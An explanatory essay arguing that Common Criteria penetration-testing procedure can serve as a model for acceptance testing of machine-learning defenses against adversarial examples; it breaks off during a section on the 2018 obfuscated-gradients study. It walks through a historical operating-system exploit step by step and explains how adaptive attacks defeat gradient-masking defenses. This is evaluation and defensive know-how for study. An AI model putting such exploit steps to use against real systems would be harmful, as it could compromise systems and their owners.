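# Common Criteria Penetration Testing as a Model for Adaptive-Attack Requirements in Machine-Learning Acceptance

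## Common Criteria evaluation, machine-learning defenses and the argument that links them

The Common Criteria is an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408, for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. Government agencies from twelve countries contributed to the 2022 version (Common Criteria, 2022), among them the US National Security Agency and the Swedish Defence Materiel Administration. A companion document, ISO/IEC 18045, contains the evaluation methodology (CEM), which sets out the minimum work an evaluator must do. That work includes attacking the product. The evaluator reads the vendor's design documents, guesses where the product could break, tries to break it there, and judges the result against a stated level of attacker strength.

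An attacker can slightly alter an image, a sound or a file so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, and vendors offer defenses against this. A military buyer who orders an image-recognition system with such a defense has to decide on delivery whether the defense works. This is hard to test for reasons a Common Criteria evaluator would recognise, so the Common Criteria procedure is an obvious one for the buyer to borrow.

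The standard is still being revised. In May 2026 ISO/IEC published a fifth edition of its first part, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), which mainly updates terminology, changes the form of some claims and corrects mistakes. The 2022 text is still a sound guide to the standard's structure.

### Who does what in an evaluation

The *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) assigns duties to four parties in a Common Criteria evaluation. The sponsor commissions the evaluation, makes the agreements and ensures that the evaluator receives the evidence. The vendor, called the developer in the standard, builds the product and supplies the design evidence on the sponsor's behalf. The evaluator, an independent laboratory or a government team, examines the evidence, tests the product and reports the results. The evaluation authority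 runs the evaluation scheme, monitors the evaluator and issues the certificate.

Different organisations must fill these roles to prevent undue influence on the outcome, except that the vendor may also be the sponsor. The party with the most to gain from a pass can therefore commission the evaluation, which leaves the evaluation authority as the main check on the evaluator. The authority must satisfy itself, using criteria it chooses, that the evaluator is technically competent, and it confirms or rejects the evaluator's overall verdict.

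Every item is inconclusive until the evaluator marks it pass or fail, and the overall verdict is a pass only if every item passes. An item also fails if the vendor's evidence is incoherent or plainly contradicts itself, so a sound product can fail because of poor documents. The evaluator gives the reasons for each verdict in a technical report and must raise a separate observation report for any failure.

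### The Security Target and the Protection Profile

The vendor typically writes the Security Target, which defines what the evaluator tests. Part 1 of Common Criteria (2022) describes two uses for it. Before and during the evaluation, it is the agreement between vendor and evaluator on the exact security properties and scope. Afterwards, buyers can use it to see what the evaluator examined.

A security target first identifies the evaluated product (the "target of evaluation", or TOE), including its version number, and draws its physical and logical boundary. It then states which standards and profiles the product conforms to. Next, it describes the security problem, which consists of the threats, the policies of the organisation that will use the product, and the assumptions about its surroundings. The author then divides the solution between objectives for the product and objectives for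 its environment, and translates the product's objectives into requirements from the standard's catalogue. The author may define a new requirement if the catalogue has nothing suitable. The document also lists the assurance requirements, meaning the evidence and evaluator work that will support confidence in the product, and ends with a summary of how the product meets each functional requirement.

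The evaluator checks only the product and assumes that its environment is correct. For example, an operating system's Security Target may require that outsiders on an untrusted network can reach the machine only by one file-transfer protocol, and leave the buyer to install a firewall that enforces this. According to the guide to vulnerability assessment from Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a weakness that attackers cannot reach while the assumptions about the environment hold does not cause the product to fail evaluation. Neither does a flaw that lets someone halt the service, if the Security Target contains no security function that the halt would compromise.

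A buyer who reads only the certificate can therefore be mistaken about whether its assurance applies to them. Common Criteria advises risk owners to check that the security problem in the Security Target matches their own, that their environment meets the stated objectives, and that they follow the vendor's guidance when installing and running the product. If any of these conditions is not met, they cannot rely on the assurance.

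A Protection Profile does the same job for a type of product rather than a particular implementation. Buyers can use it to state what they need before any vendor has offered a product. A group of government buyers might write one for firewalls, and each firewall vendor would then write a Security Target that conforms to it, which makes the results easier to compare. The profile specifies how closely vendors must follow it. Under exact conformance, a vendor may add no security requirements beyond those the profile provides for. Under strict conformance, a vendor must include everything and may add more. Under demonstrable conformance, a vendor may meet a requirement in another way and explain how. Evaluators can also check that the profile itself is complete, consistent and technically sound.

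### The scale from EAL1 to EAL7

An Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) is a predefined package of evidence and evaluator work. Each of the seven levels gives more assurance than the one below it. The table follows Common Criteria, except that the attacker strength for EAL1 comes from IPA's guide, which is based on an older version of the standard. The last column gives each level's grade of vulnerability analysis, from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5.

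| Level | Name | Main evidence or work added at this level | Attacker the product must resist | AVA_VAN grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Interface specification and user guidance | Basic | 1 |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Basic design, security architecture, vendor's test results | Basic | 2 |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Architectural design, fuller test coverage, controls on the development environment | Basic | 2 |
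| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Modular design, source code or its hardware equivalent | Enhanced-basic | 3 |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Design descriptions in a restricted notation, well-structured internals | Moderate | 4 |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | Mathematical model of selected security policies | High | 5 |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Mathematical presentation of the high-level design, independent confirmation of all the vendor's tests | High | 5 |

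The evaluation assurance levels (EALs) measure assurance and only partly reflect the strength of the attacker. EAL3 requires more evidence than EAL2, and EAL7 more than EAL6, but the attacker that the product must resist is the same within each pair. A buyer most concerned about attacks can ask for a lower level with a higher grade of vulnerability analysis, which the standard calls augmentation. A product cannot claim a level if it omits any of that level's required parts.

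Common Criteria describes EAL4 as the highest level likely to be economically feasible for an existing product line, and limits EAL7 in practice to products whose security functions are narrow enough for extensive formal analysis. An evaluator can complete EAL1 without the vendor's help.

### Attacks on machine-learning models

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) defines adversarial examples as inputs that an adversary designs to make a machine-learning system produce erroneous outputs. This definition needs a limit on how much the adversary can change an input, since anyone can turn a picture of a truck into a picture of a tank by painting over it. Researchers usually express the limit as a distance. For a natural input $x$, an altered input $x'$ counts as an adversarial example if the model gets $x'$ wrong and $\mathcal{D}(x,x') \le \epsilon$, where $\mathcal{D}$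 measures the distance between the two inputs and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. For images, $\mathcal{D}$ is often the largest change to any single pixel, so a budget of 4 lets the attacker make each pixel up to 4 steps brighter or darker on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

The reasoning behind the budget is that small changes to a picture do not alter its content, and so do not alter the right answer. This does not suit every task. An attacker who wants to get a malicious program past a detector can rewrite as much of the program as they like, provided it still does its damage.

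Once the tester has fixed a budget, robustness has an exact meaning. One common measure is the expected worst-case loss,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\Big],$$

where $f$ is the model, $y$ the correct label for $x$, and $L$ a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The average over inputs is easy to estimate from a sample. The maximum is usually intractable, so a tester runs an attack, which is a search for a bad $x'$, and keeps the worst input it turns up. Such a search can miss bad inputs but cannot invent them. Measured robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack, is therefore never lower than the true figure on those inputs, and a feeble attack flatters every defense.

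Random trials cannot replace a deliberate search for failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

How well a tester can search for attacks depends on their access to the model. A white-box tester knows the model and all its parameters, while a black-box tester does not and may, for example, only be able to submit inputs and observe outputs, perhaps a limited number of times. Carlini and colleagues hold that even a black-box evaluation should assume the attacker knows how the defense works. They base this on Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, under which a system's security may depend on a secret key but not on a secret design. Robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box attacks, but not the reverse.

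A white-box search usually follows the gradient, which gives the change in the loss for a tiny change in each pixel. Some defenses make the gradient less useful for this search without removing the adversarial examples, which is called gradient masking. The standard remedy is an adaptive attack, which is designed against a particular defense with knowledge of how it works.

A made-up classifier for four-pixel images shows the difference. It adds the two left pixels, subtracts the two right ones, and outputs "tank" if the result is at least 32 and "truck" otherwise. A picture of a tank has values of 90 and 122 on the left and 69 and 102 on the right, so the result is 212 − 171 = 41 and the classifier correctly outputs "tank". An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 4 follows the gradient, darkening both left pixels by 4 and brightening both right pixels by 4. The result falls to 25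 and the output becomes "truck".

The vendor adds a defense that rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 before classification. The original picture's pixels become 96, 128, 64 and 96, the result is 64, and the system outputs "tank" by a wide margin. A tester runs the same gradient attack on the whole system. A tiny change to a pixel almost always leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero for every pixel. The attack therefore leaves the picture unchanged, and the tester records a pass.

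A tester who has read about the rounding step takes the gradient of the classifier without that step, makes the same changes of 4, and feeds the altered picture to the full system. The pixels 86, 118, 73 and 106 round to 80, 112, 80 and 112. The result is 0 and the output is "truck". Both tests use the same budget. The rounding amplifies the attack by turning each change of 4 into a jump of 16.

### Acceptance in military procurement

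An acceptance test is one that a delivered system must pass before the buyer takes it over. In military procurement, the contract typically sets the requirements and often the test procedure. The vendor presents the system, the government's representatives run the procedure or watch the vendor run it, and a pass normally leads to transfer of ownership and payment. Both sides usually know the procedure beforehand. This is fair to the vendor and does little harm when the requirement is a weight or a range. But when the system is a defense against a thinking adversary, sharing the procedure beforehand amounts to giving the vendor a fixed list of attacks to build against.

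A Common Criteria verdict differs from acceptance. Common Criteria states that an evaluation result does not automatically guarantee fitness for use in any particular setting. ISO/IEC also distinguishes evaluation from accreditation, the administrative step that grants authority to operate a product in its full environment, including people and premises. A buyer could make the evaluator's verdict one condition of acceptance, or could base the acceptance test on the evaluator's procedure. Either way, the buyer would still need other tests for everything unrelated to attack.

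### The shared problem and the argument for borrowing

Security evaluators and machine-learning researchers both know that a defense can fail against an attack designed for it even if it withstands all others. According to IPA, ordinary commercial security examinations consist of black-box tests that start mainly from known vulnerabilities. The machine-learning counterpart is to run a set of published attacks with default settings. Carlini and colleagues consider this insufficient because researchers have tuned those attacks only against existing defenses. In 2019 they wrote that most published defenses are quickly shown to have been evaluated incorrectly or incompletely, based on a series of studies that broke such defenses.

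The remedies differ in who carries them out. In research, the people who built a defense must try as hard as they can to defeat it, and other researchers may try later. Under the Common Criteria, a separate party does the attacking. It has a right to the design evidence, must match a stated strength of attacker, and is overseen by an authority. A buyer has good reason to prefer the second arrangement, because the vendor wants to be paid. But ISO/IEC makes no claim that the standard applies outside IT security, and notes that unsuitable methods or inappropriate products can make evaluation results meaningless.

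The argument for using the same structure in machine-learning acceptance rests on five premises. If one fails, the buyer loses a particular part of what the structure is meant to provide.

1. Design evidence lets an evaluator find attacks that generic tests miss. This is what justifies demanding the vendor's documents at all. The rounding example supports it, though not cleanly, since the picture that fooled the undefended classifier would have fooled the defended one too, and a tester could have tried it without knowing anything about rounding. Carlini and colleagues also report that an attacker can recover masked gradients through queries. What has to be settled is how much the documents add to white-box access and a broad set of generic attacks.

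2. The vendor can state the claim so that an attack either breaks it or does not. If a vendor claims robustness to changes of at most 1.5 in Euclidean distance, then an attack that goes beyond 1.5 may be informative, but it does not break the claim. Common Criteria evaluators treat weaknesses outside the Security Target in the same way. The difficulty is whether a claim this crisp still describes anything the buyer fears. Carlini and colleagues concede that budgets of this kind are highly limited as a picture of real threats, and defend them mainly on the ground that a model which fails under them will almost certainly fail under realistic ones.

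3. Evaluators can grade attacks by effort, and a buyer can set a requirement at one grade. Without this a single successful attack, however laborious, would sink any product. The Common Criteria has a score for the purpose, called attack potential, and a product with a known weakness can pass if exploiting it takes more than the required attacker has. Machine-learning evaluations commonly fix a budget and a level of access instead, and neither is a measure of the attacker's labour.

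4. Evaluators can make attacks of their own design repeatable and comparable. A vendor who fails, and a rival who passed, will both want to know that another laboratory would have reached the same verdict. IPA presents the methodology as one that yields the same results at any accredited facility. Common Criteria is more guarded: it treats repeatability as a goal, accepts that evaluators often have to trade it against keeping up with the state of the art, and admits that consistency is harder to achieve where criteria call for expert judgement. Inventing a new attack calls for a great deal of that.

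5. A competent search that fails is evidence about the delivered product. Robustness is a negative goal, in the words of Carlini and colleagues: the vendor would have to show that no attack works, and all an evaluator can ever report is that certain attacks did not. How much that is worth depends on how good the search was and on whether the product in service is still the one in the laboratory. Common Criteria expects that users will probably discover unknown vulnerabilities once a product is in operation, and that the old result may then no longer be valid.

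## How evaluators turn design documents into attacks

The first of the five premises is that design documents lead an evaluator to attacks that generic tests miss. Common Criteria evaluators apply it through the flaw hypothesis method, in which they guess at flaws and test the guesses. Testers of shared computers developed the method in the 1970s, and one of the early studies shows more clearly than the standard what the documents contribute.

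### Origins in the penetration studies of the 1970s

By the early 1970s many people shared one large computer, and the operating system had to keep each user out of the others' files. On most systems, an experienced programmer who had worked with the system for a long time and knew its inner workings could defeat these controls, according to a 1976 report from the US National Bureau of Standards, now NIST. The report omits many details of specific flaws to avoid enabling more people to exploit them. The US Air Force had evaluated the security of one such system, Honeywell's Multics, between March 1972 and June 1973. In *Security Test and Evaluation Tools*, Hollingworth, Glaseman and Hopwood (1974) called the techniques of the time "quite primitive" because they relied mainly on people reading system source code by hand.

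System Development Corporation, which ran penetration tests on its clients' computers, turned this reading into a procedure. Clark Weissman published it in 1973 and later wrote a guideline on it for the US Navy. According to Weissman (1995), in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*, a test has four stages. In flaw generation, the team lists suspected flaws. In flaw confirmation, it judges each one true, false or untested, mostly by reasoning on paper and sometimes by a live test. In flaw generalisation, it asks whether a confirmed flaw is one instance of a wider weakness. In flaw elimination, it recommends a repair or an outside control, such as tighter physical access. The slides for UC Davis' *ECS 235A, Computer and Information Security* (2025) still teach this sequence, but add information gathering at the start and treat elimination as optional.

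Ordinary functional tests come from a specification, but flaws have none, so the tester has to infer them from the vendor's evidence. Weissman arranges this evidence as a chain. The system operates securely if its hardware and procedures are sound and its code is secure. The code is secure if it matches its specification, the specification matches a model of the security policy, and the model expresses the policy the buyer wants. The tester looks for a link that does not hold. Code with no matching specification may be a back door, and a specification with no matching code means the vendor has left something out. The tester also looks for weaknesses suggested by unclear designs, incomplete interfaces, wrong initial conditions and the flaws of earlier systems.

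The method could find flaws quickly. Weissman cites a 1976 study of IBM's OS/VS2, an operating system in which people had expected flaws to be hard to find. The testers found more than twenty in under ten person-hours, and each continued to confirm about one an hour.

### A flaw in the Michigan Terminal System

Around 1980, a class of twelve graduate students applied the method to the Michigan Terminal System, an operating system with about 25,000 accounts at the University of Michigan. *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*, by Hebbard, Fishman and colleagues, reports that the computing centre gave the students its internal documentation and code listings, and that its staff spent the first few weeks lecturing to them on how the system worked.

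The system kept each user's accounting and privilege data in a protected block of memory, the system segment. A user's own program could not access this block, but it often called system routines that could, for example to read a line from a file. The program passed the routine a list of addresses at which to store the results. A hostile program might include an address inside the system segment, so the routine checked that every address lay in the user's own memory before doing its work.

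This design is weak because the list is in the user's memory, so an address that points into the list passes the check. The hypothesis is that a program can make the routine overwrite a later entry in the list with a result, after the check but before the routine uses that entry.

The line-reading routine suited the attack because it returned three things: the text of the line, its line number and its length. Suppose, with invented addresses, that the system segment runs from 5000 to 5999 and the user's memory starts at 6000. The attacker prepares a file containing a line with the number 5040 and a length of 12 characters, and builds this list:

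| Position of the entry in memory | Purpose of the entry | Address in it during the check | Address in it after the routine stores the line number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7000 | Where to store the text | 7100 | 7100 |
| 7001 | Where to store the line number | 7002 | 7002 |
| 7002 | Where to store the line length | 7200 | 5040 |

All three addresses are above 6000, so the check succeeds. The routine stores the text at 7100. It stores the line number, 5040, at 7002, which overwrites the third entry. It then looks up where to put the length, finds 5040, and writes 12 into the system segment, so the attacker has chosen both the address and the value.

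A small test program confirmed the flaw. The students worked out that a user could switch off the protection system by changing a single bit in the system segment, and then take over the whole machine. Several other routines had essentially the same flaw. Hebbard and colleagues describe the general problem as keeping the check of a parameter synchronized with its use.

Any account holder could have called the routine. The internal documents showed when the check took place, in what order the routine stored its results, and which addresses in the system segment were worth attacking. Until recently, the university had kept nearly all of this from general users. A tester without the documents might have found the overwriting trick by chance but would have had trouble aiming it. The case supports the first premise, but the size of the advantage is unknown because no second team attacked the same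 system without the documents.

### The steps of a vulnerability analysis

*CEM:2022* (2022), the Common Criteria evaluation methodology, sets out the method as a series of duties. The evaluator first confirms that the product under test carries the version reference given in the Security Target, then installs it using only the vendor's guidance. The laboratory must also reproduce any assumed conditions in the environment that affect the tests. For example, if the Security Target assumes a single point of connection to a network, the test set-up must also have only one.

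The evaluator then searches public sources for known weaknesses. At the lower grades the search concentrates on the product itself, using security mailing lists, forums and specialist publications. From AVA_VAN.3 it extends to the technologies inside the product, and the evaluator is expected to include conference proceedings and university theses. At AVA_VAN.2 the evaluator should consider research papers but need not know specific conference proceedings. Researchers publish attacks on machine-learning defenses largely as conference papers, so a laboratory working at AVA_VAN.2 could miss the paper that broke the vendor's technique and still meet its obligations.

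From AVA_VAN.2 upwards, the evaluator also searches the vendor's design evidence. The most useful document is often the security architecture description, in which the vendor explains how the security functions protect themselves from interference and why nobody can bypass them. Common Criteria treats it as the vendor's own vulnerability analysis. The evaluator tries to disprove its claims, and must make sure that tests cover the major ones at AVA_VAN.2 and all of them from AVA_VAN.3 upwards. A buyer could ask a machine-learning vendor for the same document. The vendor of the rounding defense described earlier would have to explain in it why gradient attacks fail, which would point the evaluator to the adaptive attack.

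Evaluators find some weaknesses by chance while checking documents for another purpose. Often the evaluator has only an area of concern at first, a part of the evidence that meets its requirements but still causes unease. For example, an interface specification may be complete but so complicated that a programmer could easily have made a mistake implementing it. The evaluator does not yet know of an attack and has to look further. The weakness becomes a potential vulnerability once the evaluator knows an attack method that could exploit it or has information about a known vulnerability relevant to the product.

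The evaluator next writes down hypotheses about possible flaws. In Common Criteria's examples, malformed input at an external interface may cause a failure, a buffer overflow may weaken the separation between processes, or the code may create objects that the security functions do not fully control. The evaluator ranks the hypotheses by how likely the flaw is to exist, how much effort it would take to exploit, and how much control an attacker would gain. This wording has older American origins. ATIS's glossary entry for *flaw hypothesis methodology*, which draws on a 1999 US information-security glossary, gives nearly the same ranking but uses "ease of exploiting it" where Common Criteria uses attack potential.

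Assumptions about the environment rule out some hypotheses before testing, such as an attack that requires opening the case when only authorised staff can get near the product. The evaluator records the reason for each exclusion so that the evaluation authority can question it. The evaluator also need not test a hypothesis if analysis indicates that only an attacker stronger than the grade covers could exploit the flaw, but must report it as a residual vulnerability.

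For each remaining hypothesis, the evaluator writes a test script detailed enough for another evaluator to repeat the test and get an equivalent result. Common Criteria prescribes seven items for the script, which might read as follows for the Michigan flaw.

1. Potential vulnerability: a program can make the line-reading routine overwrite its own address list after the check.
2. Equipment and set-up: a separate copy of the system, an ordinary account without privileges, and a tool for inspecting memory.
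3. Initial conditions: a file holding a line with the number 5040 and a length of 12 characters, and the address list shown in the table.
4. How to trigger the behaviour: call the line-reading routine with that list.
5. How to observe it: read the value at address 5040 before and after the call.
6. Expected results and how to interpret them: a change to 12 confirms the flaw, while an error or an unchanged value counts against it.
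7. How to finish: restore the system segment, delete the file and restart the system.

Weissman advises testing on a separate copy of the system, because a successful test can delete files or crash the system. Common Criteria lets the evaluator replace part of a test with calculation, for instance when a first result is enough to work out how many attempts an attack would need.

Evaluators may go beyond their scripted tests. Common Criteria allows ad hoc tests based on what the evaluator learns from earlier ones, as long as the evaluator documents them. If a test shows that a suspected weakness does not exist, the evaluator should find out whether the analysis was wrong or the vendor's design documents are incorrect or incomplete.

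The evaluator produces two records. The first is an overview of the testing, including the configurations and interfaces tested and the overall verdict, which lets the evaluation authority judge how thorough the evaluator was. The second is a list of every exploitable and residual vulnerability. For each one, the evaluator records how they found it, which security requirement it breaks, and whether an attacker could exploit it in the intended environment. The evaluator also records the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment that an attack needs, and converts these into a score for attack potential. UC Davis teaches that a penetration study is useful for its documentation and conclusions, whether or not the testers got in.

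The scripts make the tests repeatable, but two evaluators may still search differently. Common Criteria accepts that the approach behind a chance discovery is not reproducible, and that at AVA_VAN.3 the evaluator may be unable to describe the search steps beforehand. It calls for a record afterwards and relies on the evaluation authority to monitor the evaluator's knowledge and experience.

### The five grades

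The evaluator's duties grow with the grade. The table shows the evidence available at each grade, and each row adds to the rows before it.

| Grade | Evidence available to the evaluator | Kind of analysis | Attacker the product must resist | EALs that include it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Security Target, user guidance, public information, the product | Public search only | Basic | EAL1 |
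| AVA_VAN.2 | Adds the interface specification, product design and security architecture description | Public search and unstructured analysis of the evidence | Basic | EAL2, EAL3 |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Adds a selected part of the source code or its hardware equivalent, and results from testing the basic design | Public search and focused analysis, with sampling allowed | Enhanced-basic | EAL4 |
| AVA_VAN.4 | Adds the rest of the source code or its hardware equivalent | Public search and methodical analysis of all the evidence | Moderate | EAL5 |
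| AVA_VAN.5 | Same as AVA_VAN.4 | Same as AVA_VAN.4 | High | EAL6, EAL7 |

In an unstructured analysis, the evaluator reads the documents with generic kinds of attack in mind and draws on experience of similar products. In a focused analysis, the evaluator follows up the areas of concern and examines a representative sample of the remaining evidence. In a methodical analysis, the evaluator plans in advance what to examine and how, agrees the approach with the evaluation authority, and shows that it covers everything the vendor supplied.

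AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 assume the same attacker, but AVA_VAN.2 adds the evaluator's own search through the design, which can uncover unpublished weaknesses. AVA_VAN.5 repeats the work of AVA_VAN.4 as far as possible, and the main change is that it assumes a stronger attacker.

#### Why source code arrives at AVA_VAN.3

Some flaws appear only in the implementation. A programmer may leave in test code, a debugging tool or an undocumented entry point, and no design document will mention it. Common Criteria also notes that source code incorporates the design decisions made at every more abstract level, so an evaluator who reads it with the interface specification sees both what an attacker can reach and what happens behind it.

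At AVA_VAN.3, Common Criteria lets the evaluator limit the search for vulnerabilities to evidence that an attacker could obtain. If the vendor keeps the design and the code secret, the evaluator may consult them only to follow up areas of concern. Carlini and colleagues instead advise evaluators of machine-learning defenses to assume that the attacker knows the design. A machine-learning buyer who copied AVA_VAN.3 unchanged could pay for an evaluation in which nobody studied the defense closely because the vendor had kept it confidential.

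Source code is also less useful to the evaluator of a learned system. The code for a preprocessing step such as rounding is short, and a reader can spot the problem in it. But the model's behaviour comes mostly from millions of numbers set during training, which no one can read for errors the way the Michigan students read listings. For that part the evaluator has to rely on running the model, and much of Weissman's reasoning on paper has no equivalent.

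#### Why a methodical analysis may not sample

At AVA_VAN.3 the evaluator may read a subset but must justify the choice. For example, the evaluator could trace a few security requirements through every level of design, or examine the parts that bear on recent warnings from the evaluation authority. From AVA_VAN.4 up, Common Criteria forbids examining only a subset.

A sample is good evidence of the general quality of a vendor's work but poor evidence that the product has no serious flaw, because an attacker does not choose a part of the product at random. As Weissman remarks, the attacker need find only one flaw, while the vendor has to fix all of them. A moderately capable attacker has the time and skill to examine the parts that a sample left out, so the claim that a product resists such an attacker needs complete coverage. An evaluator who reads everything may still miss a flaw, but the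 plan lets the authority see that the evaluator skipped no document.

### An open-ended test in a contract

Weissman objected to putting this kind of testing into military acceptance tests. An acceptance test shows that a product meets its specification, but a penetration test has no specification and no natural end, so he thought no sensible vendor could bid on one. Most penetration tests, he reports, stop when the money and resources run out. The government side replied that security was a requirement the vendor had accepted by bidding, like performance or schedule. Vendors answered that they could control how they met a performance requirement but not how long government testers would look for flaws, and that their staff stood idle in the meantime. Weissman left the dispute open, but noted that in recent contracts penetration testing came before acceptance where the government reimbursed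 the vendor's costs, and after acceptance where the price was fixed.

The Common Criteria grades address part of this objection. At AVA_VAN.3 the product fails only if an attacker of less than moderate strength could exploit a weakness, and the evaluator need not look for anything harder to exploit. The vendor therefore knows before signing how strong the attacker will be, but not which attacks to expect. The grades do not limit the hours of work, though a vendor with a fixed-price contract would want that limit too. Weissman suggests a team of about four for no more than six months, because testers tire and find fewer flaws after that.

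The buyer has to decide what to do about residual vulnerabilities. In the American evaluations that Weissman describes, the government kept the detailed results confidential but shared them with the vendor, and senior managers at the user organisation received a summary. If the vendor could not repair a flaw in time, evaluators might recommend stronger physical protection or higher clearances for users. An approving official then decided whether to operate the system despite the flaw.

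### Five generic kinds of attack

From AVA_VAN.2 upward, the evaluator must consider five categories of attack when forming hypotheses, along with any weaknesses the evaluation authority lists for that type of product.

**Bypassing** means getting around a security function without defeating it. An attacker may call operations in an unexpected order to skip a check, take over the privileges of a program that exits abnormally, or read secrets from memory that the system did not clear. The Michigan flaw is a bypass, since Common Criteria lists the delay between a check and the use of what was checked as one thing to exploit.

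**Tampering** means changing or disabling the security function itself. An attacker may alter its configuration files, fill the audit log until recording stops, or feed it input that overflows a buffer. An attacker with physical access may swap the product for another during delivery or disturb a chip's power supply to cause errors.

**Direct attack** applies to mechanisms that rely on probability or the number of possible combinations, such as passwords and random-number generators. The attacker uses the mechanism as intended and tries to succeed by guessing. If the vendor's documents state a figure, such as how many log-in attempts are possible per minute, the evaluator must confirm it independently. The analysis does not cover weaknesses in the cryptographic algorithms themselves.

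**Monitoring** means learning secrets by watching the product in normal use. The time a computation takes can reveal something about a key, and an attacker can measure that time over a network. Measuring power consumption requires the attacker to be nearby. Monitoring also includes covert channels, through which two programs signal to each other using a shared resource. Evaluators usually need specialised techniques to find these channels.

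**Misuse** covers cases where users unintentionally operate the product insecurely. This can happen because the guidance is incomplete or so burdensome that users ignore it, or because the product doesn't warn an administrator who misconfigures it. The evaluator compares the guidance with the interface specification to find omissions and considers whether users would notice in time that the product had entered an insecure state.

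An adversarial example fits none of these headings neatly. The altered picture is a valid input, the attacker skips no security function, and the model processes the picture as designed. Direct attack comes closest, since the attacker submits inputs to a mechanism that is usually right and looks for one it gets wrong. An evaluator working only from the five headings might never think of adversarial examples. Known attacks on machine-learning models would naturally belong in the list that an evaluation authority supplies for a type of product, but the authority would have to compile that list and keep it up to date.

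### The 2026 editions

The evaluator's steps are in ISO/IEC 18045, not in the part of the standard revised in May 2026. ISO/IEC put the final draft of the next edition of ISO/IEC 18045 to a vote between 8 December 2025 and 2 February 2026. The draft's contents list keeps the same five grade names, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5.

The draft changes the status of the annex on vulnerability assessment, which contains the five headings, the explanation of focused and methodical analysis, and the scoring of attack potential. The annex is informative in the 2022 text, meaning that it offers guidance, but normative in the draft, which makes it part of the standard proper. Individual sentences in a normative annex may still only recommend, but a laboratory could no longer dismiss the whole annex as optional. Since a contents list does not show changes of wording within a grade, a contract that borrows these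 steps should name the edition it uses.

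## How adaptive attacks on machine-learning defenses are designed

Machine-learning researchers developed something close to the flaw hypothesis method without a standard or an evaluation authority. Conferences kept accepting defenses against adversarial examples that other teams soon broke, and a few of those teams recorded how they did it. Their records are good evidence about the first premise because the teams usually had a description of the defense, its source code and a working copy, as a Common Criteria evaluator does.

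Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, hold that an adversary should construct an adaptive attack only after the designers have fully specified the defense, and that only the threat model should limit the attack. The threat model is the designers' statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do, so it serves much the same purpose as the Security Target. If the designers change the defense after a test, an adaptive attack must account for the new version.

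### The steps of an adaptive attack

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account. It records their work on thirteen defenses, including the ideas that failed. The work on each defense has four main steps, and each step has a counterpart in the evaluator's procedure.

The researchers first search the paper and then the source code for reasons the defense might still be vulnerable. This step corresponds to the Common Criteria evaluator's search of the design evidence. They found that knowing what the code does is often more useful than knowing the theory behind the defense. The code of one defense took the exponential of a number and then the logarithm of the result. These two operations cancel out mathematically, but in computer arithmetic they made the gradients unstable, and the researchers broke the defense by removing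 them.

Next, the attackers guess why standard attacks fail. Common Criteria evaluators do the same when they turn an area of concern into a potential vulnerability. The attackers test their guesses with small experiments, such as plotting how the loss changes as an image changes, switching off the defense's randomness, or attacking the classifier without its preprocessing.

The attackers then choose an objective, the quantity that the attack will try to increase. This corresponds to the steps in an evaluator's test script for triggering the flaw. The objective has to cover the whole defended system, and it is easy to get wrong. One of the thirteen defenses had a classifier and a separate detector for each class, and the system accepted the classifier's answer only if the detector for that class agreed. The designers' own attack first made the classifier give a wrong answer, and then raised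 the scores of all the detectors except the one for the true class. Only the detector for the classifier's wrong answer mattered, so the attack wasted much of its perturbation budget on the others. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a wrong class in advance, pushed the classifier towards it, raised the score of that class's detector, and repeated this for every wrong class. Robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11% with the system set to reject 5% of genuine pictures.

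Finally, the attackers check that the attack works. In the Michigan case, the tester could check whether the flaw was real by reading one memory address. When an attack on a classifier fails, the result doesn't show whether the model is robust or the attack is faulty. The table combines checks from Athalye and colleagues and from Carlini and colleagues.

| Check | Result to expect if the attack works | Reason |
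|---|---|---|
| Double the number of search steps | Success rate stays the same | The search has already found what it can |
| Enlarge the perturbation budget | Success rate rises, and reaches 100% with no limit | Any classifier fails if the attacker can replace the whole picture |
| Compare with a single-step attack | The many-step attack does better | A many-step attack that does worse has probably got stuck |
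| Compare with attacks that use no gradients | The gradient attack does better | It has more information about the model |
| Try 100,000 random changes within the budget | They find nothing that the attack missed | A directed search should beat guessing |
| Run the attack on a defense already known to be broken | It succeeds | A failure points to a fault in the attack |

Common Criteria similarly instructs the evaluator to find out why a test contradicted the analysis, but it has no such list. The attack software can also be at fault. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that researchers' methods for judging attacks are often flawed and introduces a public ranking of attack implementations.

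An attack that defeats one defense may also work against others, which is Weissman's flaw generalisation. Tramèr and colleagues found that one simple attack defeated several defenses that try to detect adversarial examples. The attack alters a picture so that its output scores nearly match those of a genuine picture of another class.

### The 2018 study of obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018 that were presented as resistant to white-box attackers, but without mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that results from how the defense is built. The team broke six of these seven completely and the other partly, within the limits each paper had set for attackers.

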